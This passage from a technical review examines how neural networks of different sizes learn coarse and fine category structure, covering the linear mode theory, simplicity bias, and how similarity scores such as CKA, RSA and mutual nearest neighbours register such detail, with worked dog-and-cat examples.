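A hidden layer with r units can represent at most r modes. In a linear network, the remaining squared error is the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes, so the network minimizes it by keeping the r strongest. If the mode that separates dogs from cats has strength 4 and the mode that separates breeds has strength 1, a network with one hidden unit has an error of 1² = 1 if it keeps the first and 4² = 16 if it keeps the second. A narrow network at its optimum therefore resembles a wide network that stopped training early, because both have the strong modes and lack the weak ones.

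The same reasoning applies to Huh and colleagues' table of pointwise mutual information. If a network is too narrow to reproduce the whole table, its best approximation in squared error would keep the largest modes, which usually carry coarse structure.

Huh and colleagues expect small networks of different design to learn different approximations. But in the linear theory, two networks of the same small width, trained on the same data, keep the same modes, so they agree as well as two large ones do. Extra width therefore adds detail without increasing agreement. The two small networks can differ only if modes at the cut-off are equally strong, for instance if two breed distinctions have the same strength and there is room for only one.

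Most of these results need strong assumptions. The learning-time formula holds for deep linear networks with small initial weights, squared error and uncorrelated inputs. The rule about keeping the r strongest modes also assumes a linear network and squared error. A network that only classifies can separate more categories than it has dimensions, as with the ten classes around a circle. Coarse distinctions come first in both results only if the data have the right kind of hierarchy.

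### Skills in order of use

The quantization model doesn't require linear networks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction depends on a large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th most used skill falls off as

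pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. If every skill takes C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about N/C of them. Its loss, above an irreducible minimum, then falls in proportion to N^(−α).

If each skill took 1,000 parameters, a million-parameter network would learn the 1,000 most used skills, and a billion-parameter network would learn the million most used. If recognising dogs ranked 300th and telling two rare terrier breeds apart ranked 40,000th, both networks would recognise dogs, but only the larger one would tell the terriers apart. However, this order depends on how often each skill is used, not on how broad it is.

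Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with hidden layers of 10 to 500 units on 500 artificial tasks of unequal frequency. Each task was to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Wider networks solved more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent, and each task was solved only above an approximate network size. The pattern was noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random initial weights influenced which tasks a network learned. If so, two small networks could learn different rare tasks.

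The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on the same text at several sizes, the loss fell as a power of model size with α of about 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cut the loss by about 17 per cent. But on most individual words, prediction improved at several sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such words depends on several skills. They concede that a smooth process might explain the results more simply, and that larger models might learn different things from smaller ones instead of learning the same things and then more.

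*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta model treats skills as independent, when some build on others. It also argues that the quanta researchers extract from networks often don't correspond to recognisable skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues that a network's design may make some tasks impossible for it, however frequent they are. If so, a small network might miss common distinctions as well as rare ones.

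### Coarse-to-fine learning in trained networks

The most direct evidence for images comes from *Hypernym Bias* by Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025). They trained four types of network, including a vision transformer, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After each pass through the data, they checked whether the predicted class at least belonged to the right broad group: artefacts, animals or everything else. As a control, they sorted the same classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

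ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy on the three real groups in 6 epochs, but took 64 epochs on the random groups. The random groups were just as large, so the faster learning on the real groups reflects the meaning of the categories and not just the ease of guessing among three. Highly nonlinear networks can therefore learn coarse distinctions first.

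Malashin and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18. On the 1,000 classes, the error rate was 30.2 per cent for the smaller network and 21.0 per cent for the larger one, a cut of 30 per cent. On the three broad groups, it was 3.7 per cent for the smaller network and 2.3 per cent for the larger one, a cut of 38 per cent. Error fell by at least as large a proportion on coarse distinctions as on fine ones. This doesn't fit the simple picture that the small network already has the whole coarse structure and lacks only detail.

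The coarse structure weakened after the networks had learned it. The distances between classes in the top layers matched WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, most closely in the middle of training, with a correlation of about 0.6, and less closely afterward. If training continues long enough, classifiers tend to place all classes at equal distances from one another, which keeps the breeds apart but removes the information that a spaniel is more like a terrier than like a truck.

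For language models, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the table of properties with a table of which words can follow which contexts. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sentences about animals and plants. The network separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. Their proof that stronger modes are learned first covers only squared error, but language models are normally trained with a different loss. Their description of the final geometry also assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as there are words in its vocabulary, which is rarely true of real models.

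*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found the same order in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar with three levels of category. The broadest categories had formed by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

This order is less clear when models learn from natural text. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined 450 saved stages of training of the language model GPT-2 small. They compared its predictions after verbs such as "give", which take a recipient, with those after verbs such as "go", which take a destination. Predictions for the two classes began to diverge only 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within either class did. For another pair of classes, represented by "speak" and "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences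 between classes peaked by step 3,000 at the latest, whereas differences within classes kept growing until training ended at step 400,000.

### Does a larger model learn the finer levels?

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested the linear theory in language models of different sizes. They arranged eight invented entities with nonsense names in a three-level tree, so that entities on nearby branches shared more properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the normal training text of partly trained models for 5,000 steps. After this training, but not before it, a clustering method recovered the whole tree from the representations of a one-billion-parameter model and nearly all of it from those of a 160-million-parameter model. The theory's prediction about representations therefore held in nonlinear networks.

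Sobotka and colleagues taught models a new property of one entity and measured how much more readily they extended it to the entity's closest relative than they did properties learned for more distant entities. Unexpectedly, in models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, this preference generally weakened with size within each of the two model families. Larger models memorised the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that small models rely more on shared categories because they cannot store every fact quickly enough.

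Another explanation, consistent with the linear theory, is that larger models might have learned more of the finer modes. As a network learns these modes, the representations of related items move apart, and the network extends new facts less readily from one item to another. Under either explanation, the larger models would be more specific, but the experiment measured how they generalised and did not compare the detail in their representations across sizes. It also used a fixed amount of data and a tree of eight entities, which is much simpler than the animal kingdom.

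### Storing a fine feature and computing it

Even small networks usually have enough dimensions to represent dog breeds separately. ImageNet contains about 120 breeds, and 119 dimensions are enough to place them all equally far apart. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions. If the number of dimensions were the only limit, such a network could keep only the strongest modes without losing any breeds.

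Computing the breed from the picture may be the harder task. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, each item has its own input signal, so the network doesn't have to identify the animal. An image network receives only pixels. To separate spaniels from terriers, it needs detectors for features such as ears and coats that work in any pose or light, and these require parameters in many layers. A small network may therefore be able to represent the breed but have too few parameters to compute it from an image.

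Finding a feature during training can also take more resources than using it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, analysed odd-or-even tasks like those in the quantization experiment. Once a network has identified the k relevant bits among D, it needs only about k hidden units, however large D is. To find those bits, it needs a much more varied set of units, or much more precise feedback from the data. In one version of their model, the effective width R and the number of fresh examples N must satisfy roughly

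N × R ≈ D^(k−1)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. With three relevant bits among 100, the right side is 10,000. A network with a tenth of the effective width would need about ten times as many examples. These results concern idealised two-layer networks and a task designed to be hard, so they don't predict how much width dog breeds require. They do show how a small network could fail to learn a feature that it has enough units to represent.

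By this formula, more data can make up for a smaller network. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that this can fail when a network learns many tasks at once. Frequent tasks keep changing the parameters that a small network has begun to use for a rare one, so the network partly learns the rare task and then forgets it before the next example arrives. One experiment kept a task's average frequency constant but delivered its examples in larger batches at longer intervals. Performance on the task got worse as the intervals grew. If this is right, a small model cannot learn some rare tasks even with unlimited data.

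The two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues consider a single task, so the network doesn't have to share its parameters with other tasks. Together, the results suggest that a small network trained only on dogs might learn breeds that a network of the same size would miss if it also had to learn thousands of other categories.

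## Controlled experiments: does the preference for simplicity grow with model size?

Huh and colleagues claim that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias" toward simple solutions. A clean test would train networks that differ only in size on the same data until they fit it equally well, then check whether the larger ones learned simpler solutions. Equal fit matters because a small network can seem to prefer simple solutions when it just lacks the capacity for complex ones. Few experiments meet all these conditions, but those that come closest suggest that the answer depends on whether networks are made deeper or wider.

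### Larger language models and simple number sequences

The most direct support for the claim comes from language models. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) measured how much probability versions of GPT-3 gave to number sequences of known complexity. They generated the sequences from small arithmetic expressions containing the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it.

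The probability the models gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

Larger models may simply be better at continuing a pattern once they detect it, which could also explain this result. A language model's probability for a sequence is the product of its probabilities for each successive number. Suppose two models both detect the rule behind a sequence, but one gives each of the last five numbers a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.5. The first model then gives the five numbers together a probability of 0.59, while the second gives them 0.03. The first model predicts better, but it doesn't necessarily have a stronger preference for simple rules. The larger GPT-3 versions did become confident earlier in the sequences.

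A stricter test would give models a choice between rules that fit the same data equally well. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. Comparing the probabilities that models of different sizes assign to such continuations would come closer to measuring a preference.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 before any training, using binary sequences of ten symbols. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest repeating block. Untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained networks showed an even stronger preference. Training on structured text therefore adds to the initial bias, so a larger model might show a stronger preference simply because it learns more from the same text.

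In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a small image network, with ViT-B/16, a large vision transformer. The large network did better on ImageNet but significantly worse on two smaller collections of photographs. They then averaged the two networks' outputs, adding a preference for simplicity by penalizing the weight given to the large one. The combination did well on both small and large collections. Because the two networks differ in design as well as size, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size either. But it shows that a larger network's simplicity bias isn't always strong enough for it to match a smaller one when data are scarce.

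### Depth lowers the rank and width raises it

The claim has better support for depth. Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks have kernels of lower effective rank, meaning that fewer directions carry most of the variation. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* tests depth and width separately. The researchers added a stack of fully connected layers to ResNet-20, an image network, and trained the result on handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the stack from one to eight layers at a width of 50, then varied its width from 50 to 200 with three layers. Every network soon classified almost all the training images correctly, so the networks were compared at nearly equal fit.

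With one added layer, the effective rank of the average output scores was about nine, the value for ten equally spaced classes. Adding more layers lowered the rank, while adding width generally raised it. Both add parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the rank rises or falls.

A simplified linear version of the network shows why depth has this effect. While the outputs are still small, a direction of strength a grows at a percentage rate proportional to

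a^((L−1)/(L+1))

where L is the number of layers in the stack. With one layer, the exponent is zero and all directions grow at about the same percentage rate. With three layers, the exponent is one half, so a direction that starts four times as strong as another grows at twice the percentage rate. Strong directions pull further ahead, and some weak ones never catch up.

Greater width works against this because the effects of the many random starting weights average out, so all directions begin with nearly equal strength. The proof covers the limit of infinite width and very small starting weights, but the experiments showed the same tendency at ordinary widths.

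Among 45 networks trained on the digits, those with a lower effective rank tended to do worse on new images. This weakens the link to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which simplicity bias leads networks to good solutions. The bias toward low rank may also be weaker in standard networks. Many of these have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. The researchers suggest that these connections may help explain why low-rank arrangements seldom appear in practice. Today's language models generally have them too.

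### Sixteen classes in four dimensions

A low-rank representation can still distinguish many classes. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that, if training starts from a particular symmetric set of weights, the network can tell K classes apart with only log₂ K independent directions, so four are enough for 16 classes. In simulations with 16 classes, the average effective rank fell from 15 with one layer to about 4 with many layers. Other starting weights allow even fewer directions, and the circular arrangement needs only two.

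The four-dimensional solution works like a binary code. Suppose each of 16 dog breeds has its own combination of four yes-or-no traits, such as large or small and long-haired or short-haired. Each trait is one dimension, with the value 1 or −1. The network scores a breed by multiplying its code by the animal's code, trait by trait, and adding up the results. The correct breed always gets the highest score, 4. A breed that differs in one trait scores 2, and the rest score less.

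The table compares the similarities in this arrangement with those in the 15-dimensional arrangement, on a scale where identical representations score 1.

| Breeds compared | 15 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Same breed | 1 | 1 |
| Differ in one trait | −0.07 | 0.5 |
| Differ in two traits | −0.07 | 0 |
| Differ in three traits | −0.07 | −0.5 |
| Differ in all four traits | −0.07 | −1 |

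All 16 breeds are distinct in both arrangements. In the one with more dimensions, every pair of breeds is equally similar, while in the one with fewer dimensions, some pairs are more similar than others. A lower-rank representation can therefore have more fine structure.

In the theoretical model, however, that structure would be arbitrary. The training data contain no information about which classes resemble each other, so the starting weights determine which directions remain. Two networks could give the same breeds different codes and place different breeds close together. The researchers also found that networks of the same width could end up with different ranks, whereas all networks that reach the equally spaced arrangement have the same kernel, apart from its scale. In this setting, a stronger bias toward low rank could make representations less alike, which is the opposite of what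 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis requires. Real photographs contain information about which breeds look alike, and this might lead networks to similar codes.

### Width and the first features a network learns

In some networks, extra width leaves the bias unchanged. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights, in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. At first the network's output is close to zero for every input, so the hidden units hardly influence one another. Each unit's weights grow at a rate that depends on how well its response matches the labels. The units that respond to the best-matching directions in the data soon have much larger weights than the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that these directions depend on the data and not on the number of units.

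The main example has four clusters of points, at the top, bottom, left and right of a plane. The left and right clusters belong to one class and the top and bottom clusters to the other, so no straight line separates the classes. The best-matching directions point at the four clusters. In an experiment with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all ended up pointing in one of these four directions, so the large network behaved much like a network with four units.

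Width does matter if the network is too small to find every direction. For tight clusters, the formula that Tsoy and Konstantinov derive gives these approximate lower limits on the chance that random starting weights lead to all four:

| Hidden units | Chance of finding all four directions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 99% |

Two networks with five units could easily miss different directions, while two networks with 20 units would almost always find all four. Wider networks would then be more alike because they have the complete set of features. This would produce the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe without the stronger preference for simple features that they propose as its cause. The proof applies only to the early and middle stages of training in networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show that large modern networks converge in this way.

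### When an easy cue crowds out a harder one

Other experiments give a network two cues and record which one it uses. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half of the picture was enough to identify the class.

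They then shuffled one half at a time between test pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.5 with the digits shuffled and 1 with the photographs shuffled. The networks therefore relied on the digit alone, although they could have used both cues.

On artificial data, networks preferred the easy cue even when it was less reliable. One coordinate separated the classes with a single threshold but was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent. Other coordinates allowed perfect accuracy but needed several thresholds. The networks still used only the easy coordinate. In the coloured-digit experiment of Marty and colleagues, however, networks switched to the more reliable cue once they had enough data. The two results are compatible if the harder cue in the artificial data takes more bits to learn than it saves.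 Switching to it would save only 0.1 bits per example, compared with about 0.8 bits for the switch from colour to shape.

A network's representation can contain a cue that its outputs don't depend on. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained ResNet-18 on pairs of digits and photographs from ten classes, with each digit always matched to the same class of photograph. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the photograph's class from the network's last-layer representations of new, randomly matched pairs. It reached at most about 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 90 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. A classifier for the digits reached about 99 per cent. The representations therefore contained some information about the photographs, but much less than a network of this size can extract.

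This remaining information seems to have become fainter late in training. Between epochs 64 and 256, a classifier penalised for large weights lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on the photographs. Without the penalty, the classifier did not lose accuracy, but it needed much larger weights. A feature that needs such large weights contributes little to the similarities in a kernel, even though a classifier can still recover it.

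Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested a case closer to the problem of coarse and fine categories. They trained ResNet-18 to separate flowers from aquatic mammals, which was easy for it, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which was hard. When one network learned both distinctions, the gap in test accuracy was larger than when separate networks learned one each. The combined network eventually classified all its training images correctly, so the larger gap did not come from a failure to fit the hard examples. This agrees with the theoretical suggestion that a network might learn dog breeds when trained on them alone but represent them badly when it must also learn easier categories.

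The size of this effect depended on the network's design and training time as well as its parameter count. Bell and Sagun also found that which distinctions were hard varied somewhat with the network's design. A larger network might therefore have different easy features from a small one, rather than a stronger preference for the same ones.

Bell and Sagun cite work by Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger models relied more on misleading cues when those cues carried more signal than the intended features. A larger dog detector, for example, could depend more on grass in the background. This is a kind of simplicity bias, but it would lead to a good shared representation of dogs only by accident.

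### Size, data and design in parity tasks

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used more than 50,000 training runs to compare transformers with plain fully connected networks over a range of widths and amounts of data. The networks had to learn to tell whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the rule harder to find, and random label errors make it less reliable.

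The transformers performed better than the plain networks with unreliable labels but had more trouble with long strings. This is consistent with a stronger simplicity bias in the transformers, which had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting. But the two kinds of network also differed in design, learning rate and regularisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A transformer also didn't have to be large to resist memorisation. On one task with several competing cues and 8,000 examples, a transformer at a fifth of the default width setting reached about 78 per cent accuracy, far above the best plain network.

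Paren also describes a case in which a larger transformer did worse than a smaller one despite having 30 times as much data and twice as many training steps. Slow training explains this better than a strong preference for simple rules does. The table gives transformer accuracy on strings of 18 bits, first with 10,000 training steps regardless of the amount of data, and then with steps in proportion to the data.

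| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training data / new data | Steps in proportion: training data / new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the network's accuracy was still at chance, even on its own training data. With 100,000 steps, it learned the rule perfectly. The first result reflects how far training had progressed, so it provides little evidence about which solution the network would eventually prefer. The same problem affects comparisons between small and large models, because a large model that has had too little training to learn a fine distinction may appear to prefer coarse ones.

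Design choices can also change how much detail models of similar size capture. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Chronos-Bolt, a model that divides measurements over time into patches and forecasts later ones. They gave both versions a signal that combined a slow and a fast oscillation. The version with one measurement per patch captured both oscillations, while the version with 16 per patch largely missed the fast one.

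In the model with large patches, the slow and fast patterns occupied nearly separate sets of directions, and the later processing focused on the slow ones. The large patch size caused the representation to favour coarse patterns over fine ones. Vision transformers also divide their input into patches, so researchers comparing small and large vision models would need to keep the patch size fixed before attributing a difference in detail to the number of parameters.

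### What carries over to the concept of a dog

Most of these experiments measured a network's outputs or used tasks much simpler than recognising animals. They support the broad point that when an easy cue to a concept is enough for the task, a network may make little use of anything else, and making the network larger does not clearly prevent this.

The claim that the bias grows with size has weaker support. The language-model result has another possible explanation, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Greater depth lowers the effective rank in at least some networks, but greater width can raise it or leave the early features unchanged.

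A direct test would be to train image networks of several depths and widths on the same breed-labelled photographs of dogs and compare them at equal training error. If the depth results hold here, deeper networks should arrange the breeds along fewer directions, though the arrangement might differ between training runs. If the results of Tsoy and Konstantinov hold, networks should become more similar to one another as width increases, until they are wide enough to learn all the relevant features. Further width should make little difference.

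## How similarity scores register coarse and fine structure

Whether networks become more similar as they grow depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. Most of the evidence rests on three scores. Each compares two networks' representations of the same n inputs, or of n matched pairs such as pictures and their captions. The scores weight coarse and fine structure differently, so two networks can look nearly identical by one score and unrelated by another.

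### Three scores and what each ignores

Huh and colleagues rely mainly on the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN. For each input i, list the k inputs that network A places closest to it, N_A(i), and the k that network B places closest, N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The nearest-neighbour score ignores the order of the neighbours within each list, their distances, and everything beyond the k-th neighbour. Huh and colleagues chose it after finding only a weak trend with the stricter score described below. They argue that it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

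Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two kernels entry by entry. Centring subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the overall average. If K and L are the centred kernels,

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 if the kernels match up to scale. It ignores rotations of a representation and uniform changes of scale, but not uneven stretching. As Shi and colleagues point out, a distortion that keeps all distances in the same order leaves every list of neighbours unchanged and can still lower CKA.

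Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two lists. It usually uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026), RSA with centred squared distances instead of ranks is equivalent to comparing centred kernels, as CKA does.

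### Four dogs and four cats

An invented example with four dogs and four cats shows how the scores can hide detail. The dogs are an Afghan hound (large, long-haired), a greyhound (large, short-haired), a Yorkshire terrier (small, long-haired) and a chihuahua (small, short-haired). The cats have the same four combinations of size and coat.

Model A separates only dogs from cats, with one mode of strength 1.4. Model B has the same mode and also separates large from small animals within each species, with one mode of strength 0.2 for the dogs and another for the cats. Model C is the same as Model B, except that it separates long-haired from short-haired animals instead of large from small.

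In the species mode, each dog is at position 1/√8 and each cat at −1/√8, so the mode adds 1.4/8 = 0.175 to the similarity of two animals of the same species and subtracts 0.175 from that of a dog and a cat. In the size mode for dogs, large dogs are at 1/2, small dogs at −1/2 and cats at 0. This mode adds 0.2/4 = 0.05 to the similarity of two dogs of the same size and subtracts 0.05 if their sizes differ.

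| Afghan hound compared with | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Greyhound (same size) | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Yorkshire terrier (same coat) | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Chihuahua (neither) | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Any cat | −0.175 | −0.175 | −0.175 |

These kernels are already centred, since every row adds up to zero. CKA could be computed from all 64 entries, but Koepke and colleagues give a form that uses the modes directly:

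CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √( Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ² )

Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the strengths of the modes in the two models, and uᵢ · vⱼ measures how well the positions in two modes match. It is 1 for identical modes and 0 for unrelated ones.

Models A and B share only the species mode, so their CKA is

1.4² / √( 1.4² × (1.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ) = 1.96 / √(1.96 × 2.04) = 0.98

For B and C, the size and coat modes contribute nothing to the numerator, because ½·½ − ½·½ − ½·½ + ½·½ = 0. Their CKA is

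1.4² / (1.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.96 / 2.04 = 0.96

The mKNN of B and C depends on k. With k = 3, each dog's nearest neighbours in both models are the other three dogs, and the same holds for the cats, so the score is 1. With k = 1, no animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 0. For example, the Afghan hound's nearest neighbour is the greyhound in B and the Yorkshire terrier in C.

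The four dogs form six pairs. Write 0 for a pair that a model places together and 1 for a pair that it separates:

| Pair of dogs | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan hound, greyhound | 0 | 1 |
| Afghan hound, Yorkshire terrier | 1 | 0 |
| Afghan hound, chihuahua | 1 | 1 |
| Greyhound, Yorkshire terrier | 1 | 1 |
| Greyhound, chihuahua | 1 | 0 |
| Yorkshire terrier, chihuahua | 0 | 1 |

Each column has an average of 4/6 and a variance of 4/6 − (4/6)² = 2/9. Two pairs have a 1 in both columns, so the covariance is 2/6 − (4/6)² = −1/9. The correlation is −1/9 divided by 2/9, or −0.5. It is negative because the set is so small that two dogs of the same size always have different coats. With many dogs of each type, it would be close to zero.

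| Score | A with B | B with C |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| RSA, all 28 pairs of animals | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| mKNN, k = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| RSA, dogs only | undefined | −0.5 |

(Model A places all four dogs at the same point, so its nearest neighbours are random choices among three, and its distances have no variation to correlate.)

Model A has no detail within species, while B and C have different details. The first three scores are high in both cases, so a high score does not rule out missing or conflicting detail.

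### How little the small modes count

Each size mode is a seventh as strong as the species mode. CKA squares these strengths, so each size mode contributes only 0.04 of the 2.04 in the denominator, or 2 per cent. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that when one mode of a representation changes, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that mode's variance.

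The largest modes can therefore almost entirely determine the score. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest mode from an artificial representation with steadily weaker modes lowered its CKA with the original from 1.00 to 0.27.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted modes from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the weakest. They had to delete 97 per cent of the modes before CKA showed a bigger difference between the damaged representation and the original than between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the representation to judge whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80 per cent to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. An older measure, which rotates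 one representation onto the other and records the remaining distance, detected the damage after about 85 per cent of the modes had been deleted.

Rank-based RSA gives small modes more influence. Every pair of inputs counts equally in the ranking, and as Koepke and colleagues explain, small modes decide the order of pairs whose distances are nearly tied. But in a varied collection, few pairs come from the same category. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so only about 1.4 per cent of random pairs consist of two dogs. A disagreement confined to dogs would therefore barely change the RSA score for the whole collection.

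### Agreement by chance

Unrelated representations rarely score exactly zero. If network B's neighbours have nothing to do with network A's, each of the k inputs on A's list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on B's list, so the expected mKNN score is k/(n − 1). That is slightly under 1 per cent for the 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours that Huh and colleagues used, and 43 per cent for the eight animals at k = 3. This chance level is the same for networks of any size.

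CKA's chance level depends on the networks. Shi and colleagues give its exact average over all random pairings of the inputs:

chance CKA = √( PR_A × PR_B ) / (n − 1), where PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) measures the effective number of dimensions, much as the effective rank does. It equals 10 for ten equally strong modes. For models B and C it is 1.8²/2.04, or about 1.6, so their chance CKA is 1.6/7, or about 0.23. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is 0.02 for two networks with a PR of 20 and 0.29 for two with a PR of 300.

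Wider networks can have more effective dimensions, which can raise their similarity scores without any real increase in agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for representations with equally strong dimensions, the score expected by chance grows in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. This happens because the representations of unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular in a space with many more dimensions than inputs. Both networks' kernels, the matrices of similarities between inputs, then have large entries only on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and this trivial shared pattern raises the score.

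The inflation also affects related networks. In one proof by Gröger and colleagues, two representations share part of their signal, and their CKA over unlimited data would be, say, 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1.

A corrected version of CKA leaves out the diagonal of each kernel matrix, which brings its average under random pairing to zero. But Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimate of CKA from a limited sample can be right on average in every case. They propose using the squared distance between the centred kernels, without CKA's division, because it can be estimated without bias. Gröger and colleagues found that RSA's chance level stays near zero at every width they tested.

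Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates similarity scores. Huh and colleagues compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, since no one knows in advance where two networks will match. For two networks with 12 layers each, there are 144 comparisons, and for two with 40 layers each, there are 1,600. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises scores more for deeper networks.

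### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for all this by measuring the chance level of each comparison directly:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched inputs. If the result to be reported is the best score over all layers, compute that.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the picture of a collie might be matched with the caption of a truck. Use the same shuffle for all layers and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers.
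3. Do this K times, for example 200.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the real one. For a 5 per cent significance level, the threshold τ is the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

corrected score = max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

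Suppose two small networks score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.30/0.80 = 0.38 for the small pair and 0.20/0.60 = 0.33 for the large pair, so the corrected score falls with size even though the raw score rises.

Shi and colleagues object that such a reversal can come from the correction itself. CKA's chance level varies from layer to layer, and in the four families of language models they studied, the threshold followed the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. If the layers that produced the 0.60 had their own threshold of 0.20, their corrected score would be (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50, and agreement would rise with size after all. The correction by Gröger and colleagues properly tests whether the best match exceeds what a search would find by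 chance, but using it to compare the strength of agreement across model sizes is riskier. Fixing the layers in advance at least ensures that the threshold belongs to the layers being scored. The problem hardly affects mKNN, whose chance level is the same for every layer.

How researchers prepare the data can matter as much as the correction. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values in the representations before comparing them. Shi and colleagues found that omitting this step reversed the trends with model size for both CKA and mKNN in one model family.

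Shuffling all the inputs tests only whether two networks have anything in common. The species mode alone would let models B and C pass, since their CKA of 0.96 is far above the average of 0.23 for shuffled animals. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for inputs that come in groups, and the same device can test for fine structure. If we shuffle dogs only among dogs and cats only among cats, the species mode stays intact. A random shuffle of four dogs has one chance in three of making the coat groups coincide with the size groups, so the average CKA becomes

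(1.96 + 2 × 0.04 × ⅓) / 2.04 = 0.97

The real value of 0.96 is below this average, so the CKA of B and C provides no evidence of agreement within species.

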